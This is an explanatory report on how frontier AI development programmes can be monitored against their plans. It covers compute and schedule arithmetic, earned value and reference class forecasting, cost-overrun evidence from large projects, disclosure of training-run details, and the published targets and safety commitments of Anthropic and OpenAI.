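# Monitoring Frontier AI Development Programmes Against Their Plans

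## What does it mean to monitor an AI programme against its plan?

Monitoring an AI programme against its plan means comparing what a developer has spent, built and achieved by a given date with what it had earlier written down for that date. A *programme* is a developer's whole effort towards one generation of AI systems: sites, chips, research, training and release. The programmes of most interest are those of the frontier developers, the few companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among them) that build the most capable general-purpose systems. These programmes are very large. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times what it spent in the same months of 2025.

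Comparing a programme with its plan is harder than it sounds, because plans change during the work and people easily take "on plan" to mean "going well", or even "safe".

### Compute, training and serving

*Compute* is the computing work that goes into making or running an AI model, or the chips that do that work. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A *training run* is one continuous process of fitting a model to examples. Software measures the model's mistakes, adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (the *weights*), and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The size of a run is its total FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) put OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 at ten thousand times that. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International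 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of an expert review.

A run's total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the seconds they run. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days. If the supplier delivers only 80,000 chips on time, the same run takes about 36 days, unless the developer settles for a smaller one. A hardware shortfall therefore leads to a delay or a weaker model, and a plan that tracks only the budget will not show the shortfall.

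Serving, or *inference*, is the use of a trained model to answer requests. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that *training* spreads one long job across many chips and has to continue when some of them fail, while serving has to answer many users quickly as demand changes. The difference matters for planning because the developer chooses the size of a training run, while customers determine the volume of serving. Both may draw on the same chips, so a surge in customers can delay a training run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it. The article estimates that serving took at most 27 per cent of the compute bill for the first half of 2026. An outsider who sees only the total bill cannot tell whether serving has delayed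 a training run.

### From the building site to the release

The physical work comes first. The developer, or a cloud company that will rent computing capacity to it, finds a site, arranges a power connection, builds the data halls and installs the chips. Meanwhile, researchers run many small experiments to choose the design of the model, and other staff collect and clean the data.

The next stage is *pre-training*, the first and usually the largest training run. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the expert review that is the source of the 10²⁶ figure. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish, which *post-training* then refines. One of the main post-training methods is reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for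 undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can be based on checking the answer. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification. This makes post-training hard to schedule. A planner can calculate the length of a pre-training run from the arithmetic above, but nobody knows in advance how many rounds of refinement a model will need.

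Developers evaluate the model throughout this process, testing both what it can do and what harm it could do. Engineers then combine the model with other software into a usable product, as OpenAI did when it built ChatGPT around its GPT models. Release can be internal or external. Any plan should list internal use separately, because a developer's staff may use a model before outsiders know it exists. After release, the developer monitors how the system behaves and updates it.

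These stages overlap, and their relative importance has changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pre-training runs. A plan that specifies only the size of the pre-training run therefore covers less of what determines how capable the model is than it once did.

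A developer commits money long before it does the technical work. The best current evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US market regulator before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware reports from it that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Some commitments extend much further. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), a second-hand summary of reporting by Fortune, contracts last from one to twenty years, and part of the capacity will become available only between 2028 and 2031. The developer first commits to sites, power and chips, pays for experiments and staff as it goes, starts the large run on capacity it has already contracted, and collects revenue last.

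By the time a training run produces evidence about the new model, then, much of the cost can no longer be avoided. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and that about 80 per cent of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, a figure that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) repeats. A developer that gets bad results from a run can use its chips differently the following week, but it can do much less to reduce what it pays for them.

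### Baselines, variances and indicators

Most of the vocabulary comes from the oversight of public projects. *Information Technology* (2008), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, defines a project's *baseline* as its cost, schedule and performance goals. For an AI programme, it makes sense to add the benefits the developer expects from the finished system, such as revenue or faster research, because a model can reach its target score on a programming test and still attract few buyers.

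A *variance* is the difference between the baseline and the actual figure. An invented programme might show these four:

| What the plan fixes | Baseline | Actual | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $11 billion | $1 billion over |
| Time | Run ends 1 September | Run ends 15 October | About six weeks late |
| Performance | 70% of test tasks solved | 78% solved | 8 points above |
| Benefits | $6 billion first-year revenue | $4 billion | $2 billion short |

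No sum of these rows gives a single verdict, and a company that wants to sound successful can choose which row to publish.

Comparing spending with the budget can mislead, because a programme can underspend simply by being late. Suppose the plan called for $10 billion of work by June and the developer has spent $8 billion. It appears to have saved $2 billion, but if the work it has finished was budgeted at only $7 billion, it has overspent by $1 billion on that work and is $3 billion of work behind. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) sets out this method, *earned value management*, which values finished work at its planned cost, then compares that value with actual spending and with the work planned to date.

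The baseline also needs a date and a stated scope. Anthropic redacted the total of its computing commitments in the public filing, so outsiders have had to estimate it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one figure. MarketWatch put potential spending at up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK warns against treating that number as a measure of fixed liabilities or comparing it directly with the earlier $518 billion figure. The apparent increase of $289 billion in four weeks could come largely or entirely from counting different things.

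*Re-baselining* replaces the baseline with a new one after the programme has changed. This often makes sense, since comparing a project with goals it has dropped teaches little, but it is also an easy way to hide an overrun. GAO surveyed a sample of 180 large federal computing projects and estimated that about 48 per cent of all such projects had been re-baselined, half of those more than once. Managers most often cited changes in requirements, objectives or scope. GAO had found that in defence programmes a new baseline reset the measured growth in cost to zero. Congress responded by requiring the Pentagon to report against the original baseline as well as the current one. Frontier AI programmes change their aims faster than most federal projects do, so they will probably need new baselines often, which strengthens the case for keeping the old ones on file.

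A *leading indicator* moves before the result it helps to predict, which can leave time to act; a *lagging indicator* moves with the result or after it. Chip deliveries are a leading indicator of the start of a training run. A model's error rate during the run is a leading indicator of its later test scores, which researchers predict using fitted formulas called scaling laws. Revenue is a lagging indicator because it changes after nearly everything else. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) similarly suggested that, across the field, inputs such as compute, data and funding may sometimes give earlier "warning signs" of important progress than test results or the study of released systems. Early signals are weaker evidence, though, because a model can disappoint even when its chips arrive on schedule.

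### On plan, going well, safe

Whether a programme is *on plan* depends only on how it compares with its baseline, so a developer that planned to build a mediocre model and did so is on plan.

Whether a programme is *going well* depends on comparisons that its plan may not contain, with rivals, costs or what customers turn out to want. It can even be unclear whether results are getting better or worse. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Hindustan Times explains that $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting charge that grew mainly because the company had become more valuable. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of close to $1 billion. Someone who saw only the net loss would judge the company very differently from someone who saw only the operating profit, and neither could tell whether Anthropic was on plan without knowing what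 its managers had forecast.

Whether a programme is *safe* depends on what harm the systems could do and how well the developer can prevent it. Developers write safety plans too, which may name the tests that a model must undergo, the protections that must be in place, and the point at which work has to wait for them. These promises belong in a study of plans because they can be checked.

A programme can be ahead of its capability plan and behind its safety plan at the same time. Suppose that in January a developer plans to have a model by September that can complete week-long programming tasks. It also promises that no employee will use a model that capable until a set of security controls is ready, and it schedules the controls for August. The model reaches the target in June, three months early, and staff begin using it at once. The security team has not missed a deadline, but the developer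 has broken its promise to have the controls ready before anyone used the model. It set the August date on the assumption that the model would progress more slowly. A dashboard that tracked both plans only by calendar date would not show the breach.

A programme can keep to its safety plan and still be unsafe if the plan is weak or vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of such plans, covers one company whose process is "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide". The reviewers gave it 25 per cent for reporting its governance structure to outsiders, because the document lacks detail on which governance bodies take part. Without that detail, outsiders cannot check whether the right people made the decisions.

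### Who watches, and why

Managers monitor a programme so that they can move resources while it still helps, for instance by stopping a failing run and giving its chips to another team. Directors monitor it on behalf of the whole company, and their powers vary considerably. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in charge through a special class of share. On this reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to protect its public mission. If that is right, the trust could notice a departure from a safety plan and still be overruled on how to respond.

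Lenders and shareholders want early notice of slowing demand, because Anthropic owes its suppliers for years ahead while its customers can leave whenever they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). They care about a late training run mostly for its effect on sales.

Rivals monitor each other's programmes to set their own plans, and some have unusually good information. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Such a supplier knows when a competitor's computing capacity will arrive.

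The public has a claim to know about frontier AI programmes because the programmes affect it. For government programmes, GAO can cite citizens' interest in what their money buys, but private investors and customers pay for most of frontier AI. The effects on everyone else range from misuse of a powerful model to the cost of new power lines. In June 2026, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, though IBTimes UK notes that the order does not establish that Anthropic's commitments have raised household bills.

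Governments have the broadest reasons to monitor AI development. Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, made the early case for it. They argued that AI kept surprising governments, which consulted experts occasionally but had no regular statistics on AI like those they keep on inflation or traffic. They proposed that governments *measure* (gather information that reduces uncertainty about something specific) and then *monitor* (repeat the measurement over time, so that officials notice change). Governments would track released systems for harms such as bias, and track research through publications, standard tests and the compute that different groups use. Without this, they predicted, governments' knowledge would fall further behind that of companies, and they would make hurried laws after each surprise. They also warned that a measurement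 office might produce numbers that no policymaker needed.

Their proposal asked for no privileged access to companies and relied on what an ordinary customer could learn and on data that researchers published openly. That is enough to follow a field, but it gives no baseline for any one programme, because customers do not see a developer's forecasts, division of compute or internal deadlines. Belfield went further in 2024 and proposed that developers notify governments before they begin a frontier training run, and perhaps later submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. He argued that sharing the risk assessment would add little work, because developers already do a great deal of planning and internal checking before such a run. One reason he gave for asking beforehand was that people often learn what a model can do only after its training has ended, and sometimes only after its release.

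## What do other large programmes show about plans and overruns?

Governments have spent decades comparing railways, weapons and computer systems with their plans. AI developers can use the same accounting methods and learn from the record of what went wrong. The methods suit data centres but not research. The record is harder to apply, because few frontier AI programmes have finished and developers keep most of the figures private.

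### Earned value, worked through

Earned value management needs three figures for any date. *Planned value* is the budget for the work due by then, *earned value* is the budget for the work actually finished, and *actual cost* is what the finished work cost. The main formulas are:

- cost variance = earned value − actual cost
- schedule variance = earned value − planned value
- cost performance index = earned value ÷ actual cost
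- schedule performance index = earned value ÷ planned value
- estimated final cost = total budget ÷ cost performance index

Suppose a developer budgets $10 billion for a group of data centres. By the end of June, half the work is due, but the builders have finished only 40 per cent of the whole project and the developer has spent $5.5 billion. Planned value is $5 billion and earned value is $4 billion, so the cost variance is −$1.5 billion and the schedule variance is −$1 billion. The cost index is 4 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.73, which means each dollar spent has bought about 73 cents' worth of planned work. If the remaining work overruns its budget at the same rate, the data centres will cost $13.75 billion.

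That forecast is probably too low. GAO's *Project Future Performance*, a chapter of its cost guide, gives a more general formula: the money already spent, plus the budget for the remaining work divided by whichever index the analyst trusts. An analyst who expects the developer to pay extra to catch up on lost time can divide by the cost index times the schedule index (0.73 × 0.80 = 0.58), which raises the forecast to about $15.8 billion. GAO treats this figure as a worst case and the first as a best case, because once a programme is a fifth complete, the cost index usually moves by less than 10 per cent, and mostly for the worse.

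A manager might still insist on the original $10 billion budget. That leaves $4.5 billion for $6 billion of work, so each remaining dollar has to buy $1.33 of work, when each dollar so far has bought 73 cents' worth. By the rule of thumb in GAO's *Analyze Performance*, a forecast is too optimistic if the required efficiency is more than five percentage points above the efficiency achieved, and here the gap is 60 points.

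Even the better forecasts become stable only late in a project. *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* (Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) found that forecasts for US defence programmes came within 10 per cent of the final cost only at around 70 per cent completion. Two earlier studies had put that point at 50 to 55 per cent for forecasts using the cost index. The sample was only 27 contract efforts, but Vuu and colleagues agreed with the older work that the cost-index forecast is a floor for the final cost for most of a project's life. A director should therefore treat a forecast of $13.75 billion at 40 per cent completion as a minimum.

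The schedule index returns to 1.0 when the work ends, however late, because by then the builders have finished everything they planned. It also doesn't account for which tasks are late. If the cooling system slips by a month but the power connection will still finish two months after it, the opening date does not move. Planners therefore also need to trace the *critical path*, the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another.

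### Why it fails for research

Earned value works when someone can define the units of work in advance. GAO's *What EVM Is* uses the example of a railway contract to lay four miles of track in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks, the contractor has spent $2 million and laid one mile. At that rate, the line will cost $8 million and take 12 weeks.

Progress on a data centre can be measured in a similar way. Inspectors can count the concrete poured and cable laid, and the developer can give a chip order no credit until the day it arrives, then credit it in full.

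Research has no unit of progress comparable to a mile of railway track. Suppose a team has six months and $600 million to find a training method that halves a model's errors on long tasks, and it plans 100 experiments. After three months it has run 50 of them and spent $300 million. Nobody can say that it is halfway to finding the method, because experiment 51 might succeed or all 100 might fail. A manager can still report the work as "50 per cent complete", but that figure measures only the time, money and experiments used so far.

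GAO's *EVM Process* calls this kind of measurement *level of effort*, meaning that the project earns credit as time passes. Earned value then automatically matches planned value, so a team that finds nothing for six months never shows as behind schedule. GAO advises scrutiny when more than 15 per cent of a budget is measured this way, though it does not treat the figure as a hard limit. A frontier developer could easily exceed it, given the estimate that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026, which leaves at least 73 per cent for other uses.

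Official US rules recognise the problem. The Commerce Department's *1334.201-70 Policy* requires earned value for major computing developments of $25 million or more, but lets officials waive it where the nature of the work would make the results meaningless. The policy also generally discourages earned value for contracts shorter than 12 months. The Navy's *5234.203 Solicitation provisions and contract clause* bars contracting officers from applying it to level-of-effort items.

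A large training run sits between the two. Engineers fix the number of operations in advance and can count how many the chips have completed, so "40 per cent done" has a definite meaning for the computing but not for the quality of the model. A sensible developer would use earned value to track sites, chip deliveries and compute. For research, it would write down questions to answer by set dates and the results that would justify paying for the next stage.

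Even where the method applies, people can distort it. GAO warns of a "rubber baseline", which managers keep revising to match what they have spent until the variances disappear. It also found 17 months of odd entries in the contractors' data for the James Webb Space Telescope, including negative amounts of work and spending with no corresponding work. The contractors could explain the entries when GAO asked but had not always recorded the reasons.

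NASA committed to a first flight of its Space Launch System rocket by November 2018, at a development cost of $9.7 billion, but the contractors measured their progress against an internal goal of December 2017. Their reports therefore did not regularly show progress towards the date NASA had promised. An AI developer with an ambitious internal date and a cautious public one would need to report against both.

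### How far projects miss

The largest body of evidence on overruns comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates.

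The difference comes from a small number of very large overruns. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, but the overruns had no obvious upper limit. The largest in proportion was on a software customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that costs above twice the estimate fit a *power law*, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Under their fitted curve, the share of projects above twice their estimate that also exceed a larger multiple x is (x ÷ 2)^−1.3. This implies that about 41 per cent of them reach four times their estimate and about 12 per cent reach ten times. The actual number above ten times was even higher than the curve implies.

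The estimates in the sample typically included a contingency reserve of no more than 15 per cent, which is enough for an ordinary project but would cover little of the overrun on one in the tail. The tail is so fat that the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from past projects understates the risk.

Schedule overruns also have a long tail, though a thinner one, judging by the 962 projects with usable dates. The paper reviews an earlier study by Little, in which 106 software projects at one company took about twice as long as planned on average. The paper has no results on benefits. It leaves out whether the finished systems met users' needs, because measuring that usually takes surveys, whose fixed scales handle extreme values badly. A project in this dataset can therefore count as on budget even if nobody used what it built.

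The sample probably also makes the field look better than it is. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached supplied data, and firms that track their projects carefully may run them better. The researchers also excluded cancelled projects. That omission would be serious for AI, because a developer may abandon a training run and never publish its cost.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail is so long because components depend on one another, so a fault in one spreads. They simulated a system of 300 components in which about half had no links, most of the rest had a few, one had 25, and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, they made one component overrun by a random amount and passed the overrun on to everything that depended on it. The total costs followed a power law. They had chosen to include the two highly connected components and had taken the maximum overrun from their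 own data, so the simulation shows only that links between components could produce the pattern. Still, the mechanism is plausible for a training run, because its chips all have to work together.

### Forecasting from past projects

Reference class forecasting starts from the outcomes of similar projects, an approach that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the "outside view". Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, presented its first practical use, on the cost of large transport projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) applies it to government road building in three steps, which an AI developer could follow for its data centres:

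1. Identify a class of similar, finished projects. The developer collects, say, 50 data centres, with the original estimate and final cost of each.
2. Work out the spread of outcomes. Suppose half of them cost no more than 1.1 times their estimate, and 80 per cent cost no more than 1.4 times.
3. Compare the new project with that spread and adjust. If the developer's own estimate is $10 billion, a budget of $11 billion gives it an even chance of staying within budget and $14 billion gives it four chances in five. It can then move the figure if it has good evidence that this project is riskier or safer than the class.

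The method is attractive because nobody has to foresee what will go wrong. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, points out that past outcomes already include the effects of risks that no planner had identified. The method is weakest at the top of the distribution. In this invented case, the $14 billion budget doesn't show how large the overruns would be in the remaining fifth of cases, and in a class like IT they could be very large.

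Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) claims that reference class forecasting is more accurate than conventional forecasting, and cites an endorsement by the American Planning Association. The association relied on a study that Flyvbjerg co-wrote, so its endorsement adds little independent evidence.

The harder problem for AI is the first step. A frontier programme resembles several kinds of project at once:

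| Part of the programme | Nearest class | What the class can help forecast | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites, power and buildings | Construction | Cost and opening date | The largest sites have few precedents |
| Software for training and products | IT | The chance of an extreme overrun | Half the IT projects above had estimates of $0.7 million or less |
| A generation of models over several years | Weapons | How late cost forecasts settle | A military buyer specifies the product; a developer may discover what its model can do after training it |
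| The search for better methods | Pharmaceutical research | The share of attempts that fail | Drug trials have agreed endpoints; a failed training idea may leave no public record |

Drug companies expect most of their candidate drugs to fail, so they need to work out how many attempts they can afford. That seems the right way to budget for AI research too. An overrun ratio from construction would be nearly meaningless there, because using one assumes that the project will eventually be completed.

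No single reference class fits the whole programme, so the developer should forecast each part from its own class and then work out how the parts affect each other. A late power supply, for example, can delay a training run even if nothing is wrong with the run itself. The IT evidence gives some reason to expect large overruns in large programmes, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues split their projects into three groups by size and found similar tails of large overruns in all of them. But their largest estimate was $594 million, so applying the result to a programme of $10 billion or more is a guess. The best class would be earlier training programmes at several developers, but there are few of those, and rivals don't want to share their figures.

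### Optimism, understatement and the cost of stopping

Some planners deceive themselves through *optimism bias*, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar ones have gone. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky developed the theory behind the outside view, and the Hong Kong study concludes from their work that people underestimate costs, completion times and risks while overestimating benefits. For example, GAO's telescope audit found that both contractors forecast final costs that did not fit their own past performance and fell below GAO's independent range.

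Optimism alone can't explain the overruns, though. If it lowered every estimate, the typical IT project would overrun, but in Flyvbjerg's data the typical project came in on budget. (Managers can stay on budget by delivering less, which cost data alone would not show.) The fat tail of very large overruns seems to come more from planners failing to foresee how faults spread than from a uniform tendency to underestimate costs.

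Other planners know that their figures are too low. Flyvbjerg calls this *strategic misrepresentation*, and his *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes managers who see optimistic estimates as necessary to get projects started. This is hard to prove, because an outsider would have to know what the forecaster privately believed, but auditors can document the motive. GAO notes a perception that bad news about a contract could endanger both the programme and its managers. In the IT sample, organisations negotiated their budgets internally, which gives everyone involved a reason to use the figures as bargaining tools.

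The remedy depends on whether the error is honest or dishonest. Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper presents reference class forecasting as a way around both, but a promoter who wants a low estimate can pick a class of projects with small overruns. *Survival of the Unfittest* is more careful and recommends the method to managers who want accurate estimates. When managers don't want them, someone with no stake in approval has to choose the class. Comparing what an AI developer tells investors with what it tells regulators would also help, since the developer may want to look fast to investors and cautious to regulators.

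The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Development Projects Observed* (1967) that low estimates do some good. He thought that a "Hiding Hand" conceals difficulties from planners, who would otherwise never begin, and that once committed, they find solutions and achieve a result as good as they had hoped for, or better. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), Flyvbjerg and Sunstein accept that planners overlook difficulties but see this as a larger-scale form of the *planning fallacy*, the systematic underestimation of how long projects take.

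Flyvbjerg then tested Hirschman's principle and rejected it. Philipp Lepenies, Graham Room and Lavagnon Ika published criticisms, and Flyvbjerg (2018) replied in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*. He grants that benefits sometimes exceed costs by more than planners expected, but rejects Hirschman's claim that this is typical. He maintains that cost overruns with disappointing benefits are the norm.

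Flyvbjerg has the better case about what usually happens, but an investor in frontier AI may not care about the usual outcome. If one project in twenty succeeds and its returns cover the losses on the other nineteen, the portfolio can be worth funding even though the planning fallacy applies to almost every project in it. That defence needs evidence about the size of the rare successes. It also doesn't excuse a bad forecast for any particular project, since every promoter would like to be the exception.

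*Escalation of commitment* comes later, when people keep paying for a failing project because of what they have already spent. In the data-centre case, the developer has spent $5.5 billion and needs another $8.25 billion. It should carry on if the finished centres would be worth $10 billion, even though the whole project would lose $3.75 billion, but stop if they would be worth $7 billion. Long-term contracts may make a sound decision to continue look irrational from outside. If the developer has to pay $4 billion of the remaining cost whatever it decides, stopping saves only $4.25 billion, so it should finish even if the centres would be worth only $7 billion.

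The evidence for escalation is thinner than for the other two. *Lessons learned* (2025), from the UK's National Audit Office, observes that large sunk costs make it less palatable to cancel a mega-project. Yet governments do cancel them. In 2023 the UK dropped the second phase of High Speed Two, a railway that by then accounted for over a third of government transport investment. Angelis, of the Naval Postgraduate School, studied major US weapons programmes statistically and found a far higher risk of cancellation where the contractor's own forecast of final cost had grown sharply. This suggests that honest forecasts can help to stop a bad programme, which is also a reason a contractor might prefer not to give one.

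### Who should own the baseline

The UK government's major projects portfolio contained 227 projects in March 2024, with a combined lifetime cost of £834 billion. Normally one department writes the business case for a project and answers for the result. The National Audit Office finds that this arrangement can fail on the largest projects, because the department that builds a project often does not control whether the project delivers its benefits. For the East West Rail line, the transport department was responsible for the railway, but many of the expected gains in housing and growth depended on other departments and local government. Ministers disbanded the groups that coordinated this work in 2021, and no formal replacement existed until 2023.

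The company building London's Crossrail line kept a leadership dominated by civil engineers throughout the work and failed to see how early it had to start planning to make the railway's systems work together. Costs rose and the line opened late. An AI developer could make the same mistake by leaving a programme to the people who build its data centres until a model has to run in them.

The 2012 Olympics went better. Each of six workstreams had a named senior owner, the owners met as one group to take operational decisions, and a committee under the Prime Minister made the final decisions. A similar arrangement for an AI programme would make one executive accountable for the whole baseline and give each expected benefit its own owner, such as the head of sales for revenue. Someone outside the programme should keep the dated original baseline, because managers can easily loosen a baseline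 that measures their own performance.

The auditors also found that ministers had announced many budgets and timetables before anyone had properly costed the work, sometimes to fit an electoral cycle. They recommend publishing ranges for costs and dates, and suggest releasing only enough money to reach the next stage. Sponsors should know in advance what cost would make a project unaffordable and trigger a review. The Nunn-McCurdy rule puts this idea into law for US weapons programmes. If early work shows that the risks are too great, officials should advise the government to stop the project.

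This advice rests on case studies that the auditors selected from their own reports, so it cannot show how much difference any one practice makes. The Covid-19 vaccine programme also fits the advice awkwardly, because it succeeded while moving very fast, and the auditors credit early, decisive action for its results. However, nobody in government disputed its objective, whereas High Speed Two's main purpose shifted between capacity, speed and regional growth. When the purpose keeps changing, the owner of the benefits cannot be held to a fixed aim, and people can claim the project succeeded by pointing to whichever aim it met.

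## What plans do frontier AI developers set down in advance?

Frontier AI developers publish only a small part of their plans. They mostly keep budgets, chip schedules, training run designs and forecasts of the next model's abilities private. The public sees some spending projections and revenue forecasts, a few dated targets for what AI systems will be able to do, safety goals, and promises to pause work if certain risks appear. Many of these are too vague for anyone to show that a developer failed to meet them.

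### A test for plans

A plan works as a baseline only if people who dislike the answer would still have to accept it. For that, the developer has to fix four things before it knows the result:

- a quantity (how much of what)
- a date
- a method of measurement
- a named judge, ideally someone with no stake in the answer

The statement "We will greatly improve our security next year" has a date but lacks the other three elements. A statement with all four is "In June, the security firm named here will spend 30 days trying to copy a test file from our servers, and will report by 1 July whether it succeeded even once."

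The best-documented public plans come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has set dates for automating its own research. Anthropic has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and since February the framework has required it to keep a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The rules for the list are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) keeps the list itself on a web page that it updates as goals change. Some of these plans do much better on the test than others:

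| Plan | Quantity | Date | Method | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated research intern | Vague when announced | September 2026 | None announced | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | Vague | March 2028 | None announced | None named |
| Anthropic: in-house attacks on its own safeguards | Match or beat all outside bounty hunters together | 1 January 2027 | A report comparing the findings | Anthropic |
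| Anthropic: security improvements | A "strong majority" of a list | 1 July 2027 | Count the finished items | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: policy on the pace of AI | One proposal, or an explanation of why there is none | 15 January 2027 | Look for the publication | Anyone |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports on its models | One every three to six months | Recurring | Look for the publication | Anyone, plus an outside reviewer about once a year |

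The pace policy scores well, but Anthropic can hardly fail to meet it, since it can do so by explaining why it has no proposal. A plan can therefore pass the test while requiring very little. Of the items here, only the Risk Reports have an appointed outside reviewer, who checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether the results were good.

Spending and revenue forecasts specify amounts and dates better than other plans do, because dollars and years are easy to state. Promises to pause tend to state a condition but no date.

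### What a developer could disclose before a training run

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training. They also promised to share with trusted bodies, such as their own governments, details too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what a company could disclose before a frontier run begins:

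- **Dates:** when it expects training to start and end, so that government testers can keep staff free for the finished model.
- **Compute:** the expected FLOP, which show whether the run will cross a threshold that brings extra scrutiny.
- **Data:** for instance, how much biological sequence data the model will learn from, and how the company guards against tampering.
- **Capability and risk:** how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model will come near any of the company's own risk thresholds.
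- **Monitoring:** how it will watch for unexpected abilities and risks during the run.
- **Cluster:** the location, owner, energy source and total computing power of the site.
- **Security:** the physical, personnel and computer protections.
- **Evaluators:** which teams inside and outside the company will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

The time a company promises outside testers shows most clearly how disclosure creates a baseline. If a company promises a tester eight weeks and gives it two, anyone who has a record of the promise can see the shortfall when the model is released.

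Belfield's most useful point is that the first four items constrain one another. A cluster can do only so much work in a given time, so the dates limit the compute. Scaling laws suggest how much data suits a given amount of compute, and compute and data suggest how capable the model should be. Outsiders can trust each item more if all four are consistent, and any inconsistency shows them what to ask about.

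The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier needs about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer declares a run of that size lasting 90 days, the figures are inconsistent, because the cluster could do about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The developer may expect long stoppages, intend to share the chips with other work, or be planning a run three times as large as it declared. A regulator should also ask why a developer that declares ten times the compute and data of its last model expects no gain in capability.

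This check is better at catching carelessness than lying, since a developer could invent figures that agree with each other. The cluster details can help expose false figures, because outsiders can sometimes see a site's gas turbines or its link to a power plant in satellite images. Capability is the hardest of the four to check. Belfield acknowledges that scaling laws are inexact and that training runs produce surprises. Forecasts based on pre-training alone have also probably become less reliable as more progress comes from post-training.

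He considers three objections to disclosure, one of which is the burden on companies. He replies that companies already hold all of this information and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. This is convincing for dates, compute and location, because nobody can book a cluster without knowing them. It is less convincing for expected capability, where he relies on predictions that companies *should* have made to keep their other promises, since some may have only a rough guess.

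Another objection is commercial secrecy, since rivals could use the dates and compute to infer release dates, performance and costs. Belfield answers that a company can give the sensitive items to its government alone. He also thinks that disclosure to a government or the public should not raise competition-law concerns, though private sharing among rivals might. His case for public disclosure is much weaker than his case for telling governments, because he says only that the costs and benefits of publishing dates, compute and data have to be weighed.

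The remaining objection is that disclosure could help attackers. Belfield proposes that companies state publicly that their security is good enough to meet their commitments and give the details only to governments. He adds that the location of a training run will become obvious anyway, because a one-gigawatt cluster is too big to be the best choice for serving customers. This conclusion seems hasty, because Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool, so someone who finds a large site may still not know what is running there.

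### OpenAI's research intern

On a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction", though the targets were much vaguer than the dates. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the intern as a system designed to significantly speed up human research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI aimed to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and that it might "totally fail", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The company also warned on the livestream that it could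 be completely wrong about the dates, as *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety* records.

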